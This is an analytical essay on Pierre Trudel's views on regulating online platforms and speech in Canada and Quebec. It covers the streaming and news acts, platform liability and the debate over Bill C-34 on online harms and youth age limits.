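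That warning appears in the chapter on security, but it matters just as much for the duty of diligence. A duty to take reasonable measures against fake advertisements means little until someone defines "reasonable", and the largest platforms have most of the data and engineers needed to do so. Gautrais and colleagues suggest that the harmonisation committee could help identify and validate standards. To do that well, it would need its own experts and would have to be far more active than it has been so far.

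It is unclear whether Quebec has acted on the proposals for platforms, but it has acted on the related problem of intimate images shared without consent. The study had argued that the public would not accept waiting months or years for these images to be removed, and that a judge should be able to rule quickly. In 2024 the National Assembly passed a law that lets victims obtain an urgent court order against people who share such images, including altered ones. Victims still have to discover the images and go to court.

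## How does he apply this to news, culture and harmful speech online?

Trudel wants much more regulation of platforms, yet he takes a fairly strict view of when the state may limit speech. He reconciles these positions by asking who sets the limits and whether anyone can challenge them. In *Les limites à l’expression de propos controversés*, Trudel (2023) says that there is always some degree of censorship. He wants it to be able to withstand open deliberation and review by a judge.

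### When the law may limit speech

Trudel starts from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, under which people may speak freely unless a legal rule limits them. Codes of ethics and audience sensibilities are not binding limits, though judges may consider them when deciding whether a speaker behaved reasonably.

The government must also show that the legal rule meets a real and pressing need, is rationally connected to that need, restricts speech as little as reasonably possible, and does more good than harm. Courts protect political speech most strongly. They give legislatures more room when a law restricts commercial speech or protects a vulnerable group. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), one of the cases Trudel relies on, the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13.

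He also cites the court's 2021 decision in favour of Mike Ward, a comedian who had mocked a disabled young singer. Five of the nine judges held that a right not to be offended has no place in a democratic society. When the public interest is in doubt, Trudel would favour the freedom to publish.

He applied this view to search engines in a 2019 column in Le Devoir about Europe's "right to be forgotten". The European Union's highest court had considered several requests to remove search results. One came from a sect's former public relations officer, who wanted to remove a link to a press article about a member's suicide. Trudel objected that Europe was making a private company judge whether a legal article was still relevant. In Canada, he wrote, it was inconceivable to require anyone to censor a link to a lawful document.

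Quebec law has since moved closer to Europe's. Law 25 added a provision to the private-sector privacy Act that, since September 2023, has let people demand the removal of some links that cause them serious harm, even if the linked page breaks no law. The harm must clearly outweigh the public's interest in the information.

### Platform immunity and viral falsehoods

In his 2019 slides *Les médias sociaux et les processus de décision*, Trudel compared two approaches to platforms' liability for what their users post. American courts have read section 230 of the Communications Act as giving platforms almost complete immunity, while the European Union and Quebec make liability depend on what the platform knows.

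Suppose someone falsely posts that a restaurant owner poisoned customers. In the United States, the platform can usually ignore the owner's complaint without risking a lawsuit over the post, while in Quebec, ignoring a well-founded complaint is risky. However, the Quebec rule may also lead a cautious platform to remove an honest bad review, because checking it takes more work than deleting it.

In Trudel's view, platforms already have little financial reason to remove posts that hold attention, and immunity takes away the legal reason too. His slides give the example of a seven-year-old girl's death in Granby, Quebec, after which people shared images online despite court-ordered publication bans. In October 2019, Le Devoir published a report that the father's lawyer had told the judge such breaches were continuing. A platform that knew of them could have been liable in Quebec, but a complaint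 about one copy does little once thousands of people have shared others.

Viral disinformation is even harder to deal with, because much of it is legal. The Supreme Court struck down Canada's general offence of spreading false news in 1992. The knowledge rule applies if a false post defames someone or is part of a fraud. But a platform normally doesn't become liable for a post claiming that a vaccine contains microchips just because someone tells it the claim is false.

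The slides do not mention disinformation by name, but Trudel's argument about attention suggests regulating how platforms spread and profit from it, without a general ban on falsehood. His 2023 slides also suggest this approach. In them, he argued that the truth of a statement depends on the system used to validate it, and that the law must accept that several such systems coexist. This is a sensible warning to judges who have to assess journalism or research, but it is much less helpful with a post that gives voters the wrong date for an election.

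### The Online Streaming Act

Under the Online Streaming Act, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the federal regulator, can order streaming services to help pay for Canadian programmes and make them easier to find.

Trudel supported the bill, then called C-11, when he appeared as an individual before the House of Commons heritage committee on 31 May 2022. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Canadian Heritage*, he told the committee that companies profiting from a Canadian audience should help finance Canadian production, as they had under the 1991 Act. He also described broadcasting as a means of social cohesion, not simply a market, and said it should give minorities and Indigenous peoples a voice.

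In *Comparution au Comité permanent du patrimoine canadien*, Trudel (2022) asked for two changes to the bill. He called for public hearings before the CRTC issued orders, which fits his view that open deliberation makes a limit legitimate. He also objected to a clause that stopped the CRTC from requiring a particular algorithm or source code, and said it would "paralyze" the regulator. Parliament kept the clause. His objection seems exaggerated, because a regulator can demand explanations and results without choosing the software. Later in the same hearing, he praised the bill because it would let the CRTC make large platforms account for how their algorithms worked.

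Trudel rejected the claim that the bill would lead to censorship. He said the Broadcasting Act already forbade the CRTC to violate freedom of expression, so critics had to assume that the CRTC would break the law. He added that companies such as YouTube, Google and Facebook already regulated the internet, and asked whether Canadians would prefer a democratic process. A committee member gave the example of OUTtv, an LGBT channel that several streaming services had reportedly refused to carry. Trudel found this worrying because companies could exclude minorities as they pleased.

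The best reply came from Oorbee Roy, who made a living from skateboarding videos on TikTok. According to the committee's official transcript, her work did not qualify as Canadian content, although one of her videos had 7.2 million views. She feared that TikTok would have to promote programmes from established media and show her videos to fewer people. The percentages she gave were guesses, as the bill set no quota. But she identified a harm that Trudel's answer missed. When a platform has to move one video up the feed, another moves down, so a creator can lose her audience and income without being censored.

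Two other witnesses objected to the bill's scope. Timothy Denton, a former CRTC commissioner, argued that its definition of a programme could cover millions of online sources. Philip Palmer, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that federal power over broadcasting rested on radio waves, which streaming services do not use. Trudel answered Palmer that federal power might have other foundations, such as the national interest, and that the Supreme Court might have to decide. On Denton's point, he said that the CRTC could deal only with activities that had a demonstrable effect on broadcasting policy. This is only a partial answer, because it leaves the CRTC to decide which activities have such an effect.

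In November 2023 the government directed the CRTC not to regulate the programmes of social media creators, which addressed much of Roy's concern. In June 2024 the CRTC ordered large streaming services to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue to Canadian content. Several companies challenged the order in court, and the Federal Court of Appeal suspended the payments in December 2024. It is unclear how much of this money had reached Canadian producers by late 2026.

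### The Online News Act

The Online News Act applies a similar idea to journalism, though platforms that carry no news owe nothing. If a large platform and a publisher cannot agree on payment for news, even with mediation, an arbitration panel can choose one side's final offer.

Trudel's position on this law is harder to establish than his position on streaming. In his 2019 slides, he describes platforms as capturing the value of data and content that other people produce, which is close to the publishers' argument. But someone can accept that description and still think payment for news links is a bad remedy.

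Le Devoir, which has published Trudel's column, has a direct financial interest in payments from platforms. *Buyer's Remorse?* (Geist, 2023) reports that its director, Brian Myles, urged senators to pass the bill quickly. Myles also conceded that claims of platforms "stealing" news were overstated. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the newspaper's director said that Le Devoir chose to put its articles on platforms and could not do without them. The director saw the problem as how to share the value, since two companies took 80% of advertising revenue. This interest is relevant when reading a Le Devoir column on such payments, but none of this shows that the paper influenced Trudel, who was teaching broadcasting law decades before the bill.

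The strongest objection is that links benefit publishers too. Geist (2023) noted that Le Devoir had cited data attributing 70% of its web traffic to search and social media. If a law makes links expensive, a platform may remove them, and the publisher then loses both the payment and the readers they brought.

Meta did this in August 2023, when it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google instead agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. Trudel's theory of risk explains the difference fairly well, because Google's search engine would be much less useful without news, while Meta had decided that it could manage without it. In June 2026, Le Trente (2026), a Quebec journalism magazine, described a study by researchers at Université TÉLUQ of how 22 journalists and editors had adapted to Meta's block. The researchers said the block's effects on digital newsroom work were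 still poorly documented.

### The duty to act responsibly

In 2022, Trudel and Emily Laidlaw co-chaired the 12-member federal expert group on harmful content. According to Canadian Heritage's summaries, members broadly supported a "duty to act responsibly", supervised by a new regulator. This duty is close to the Montreal study's duty of diligence. Members disagreed about whether platforms should have to remove content. Many warned against defining disinformation in law, because the government would then have to decide what was true. The summaries do not attribute comments to individuals, so they do not show which side Trudel took.

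In *La diligence des plateformes et l’expression « légale, mais préjudiciable »*, Laidlaw compares this duty to product safety law. The regulator looks at the whole service, including its recommendation system, advertising and use of data, and checks whether the company has a reasonable process for finding and reducing harm. Laidlaw supports this model but thinks the comparison has limits, because making a place for speech safer affects fundamental rights in a way that making a car safer does not.

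Her main example is Molly Russell, a British girl who killed herself. A coroner's inquest found in 2022 that Pinterest and Instagram had recommended posts about suicide, self-harm and depression to her. Much of this kind of material is legal, so a duty to consider children's interests and examine the recommendation system could have covered it when a duty limited to illegal content would not.

Laidlaw would not make platforms remove lawful posts. She thinks muting and filtering tools might be justifiable, as might showing other news sources beside a post flagged as misinformation. She also distinguishes between making a platform demote content and making it promote content. Demotion may be easier to defend because nobody has a generally recognised right to an audience, but compulsory promotion could force the platform to speak. That concern could also apply to the promotion of Canadian programmes,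 which Trudel welcomed in the streaming bill.

### What Bill C-34 would do

Bill C-34 follows much of this approach. It repeats a large part of Bill C-63, an online harms bill that died when the previous Parliament ended. OpenMedia warns in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that Bill C-34 could also cover cloud storage, games and message boards.

Social media platforms would have to reduce the risk that users encounter harmful content. Noovo Info's *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique* (2026) lists what this covers:

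- intimate images shared without consent
- content that sexually victimises children or revictimises survivors
- content that pushes a child towards self-harm
- bullying of a child
- content that foments hatred
- incitement to violence
- terrorist or violent extremist content

Platforms would have to remove the first two within 24 hours. For the rest, they would have more choice about how to reduce the risk.

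According to CIPPIC (2026), an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, the bill would also set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on social media services that the government designates. Those services and pornography sites would have to check users' ages. AI chatbots would have their own rules, and a new Digital Safety Commission would regulate all of these services.

According to National's *Digital Safety Act seen as unconstitutional, unworkable*, the ban on under-16s would cover AI as well as social media, but a site could escape it by showing that it is safe for children. The threat of losing young users is therefore meant to make companies redesign their services.

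It is unclear whether Trudel has commented on the bill. The bill meets his published criteria only in part, though this is not his own assessment. Its general duty to reduce risk closely resembles what he and his Montreal colleagues proposed in 2023, but it would create a single new commission, whereas they preferred a network of existing regulators. Parliament is debating the bill openly, as he thinks it should.

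However, the bill leaves much to later regulations. Trudel has been inconsistent about this. He and his colleagues criticised AIDA for the same thing, but in 2022 he agreed with a member of the heritage committee that too much detail in the streaming bill would hamper the CRTC. He called then for compulsory public hearings, and he could reasonably ask the same of the new commission.

Getting a judge to review a platform's decisions is a more serious difficulty. A user can challenge the statute in court, but has much less recourse if an overcautious platform quietly hides a lawful post. Laidlaw notes that a court probably would not treat a social media company as part of the government, so the Charter would not bind it directly. This looks much like the arrangement Trudel condemned in his 2019 column, in which Europe asked search engines to judge lawful articles.

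### The objections and the minister's reply

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association raised this problem before the heritage committee on 24 November. Anaïs Bussières McNicoll, who runs its fundamental freedoms programme, called some of the definitions too broad and vague (Karadeglija, 2026, *L'Association canadienne des libertés civiles s'inquiète du projet de loi C-34*). She said platforms afraid of fines might restrict controversial but legal speech, or reduce its visibility without telling anyone. The association wants platforms to assess continually whether their own safety measures threaten free expression and privacy. This modest amendment would fit easily into a system already based on risk assessment.

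The age limit faces a separate Charter challenge. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thought a ban on under-16s was unlikely to survive in court, according to Droit-inc's *L'interdiction des médias sociaux aux jeunes est-elle constitutionnelle?* (2026). Opponents could say that time limits or parental consent would restrict children's expression less. The government could reply that the harm is serious and well documented. *Irwin Toy* partly supports the government's case, since the court there accepted a limit on speech in order to protect children, but an advertising ban restricts children much less than a ban on having an account.

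Age checks also affect adults. The Justice Centre (2026), a Calgary legal advocacy group, argues that every Canadian would have to provide identification, go through age verification or both. Quebec's bar supports the bill's aims but wants the Act itself to set a minimum age between 14 and 16, Vernier (2026) reports in *Réseaux sociaux*.

The minister responsible, Marc Miller, answered the committee on 1 December. Roman Baber, a Conservative member, had objected that the bill defined hateful content more broadly than the criminal law does. According to Noovo Info, Miller said the bill was regulatory, not criminal, and required platforms to reduce harm. He did not think the free speech criticisms were justified "at this stage", but was open to "reasonable" amendments. His distinction explains why the definitions differ, but platforms still have an incentive to delete too much, because a regulatory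 law can also expose them to large fines.

Another objection came from Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member of Parliament, who worried about a federal takeover because protecting young people is a provincial matter, according to *Un débat sur le projet de loi C-34 à Ottawa* (Morin, 2026). Trudel faced a similar argument over streaming in 2022. He replied that if Ottawa lacked the power, the provinces must have it, and asked whether ten sets of provincial rules would be better than one. That is a good answer to someone who wants no regulation, but it is less persuasive to someone like Ste-Marie, who may want Quebec to do the regulating, as Trudel and his colleagues proposed in 2023.
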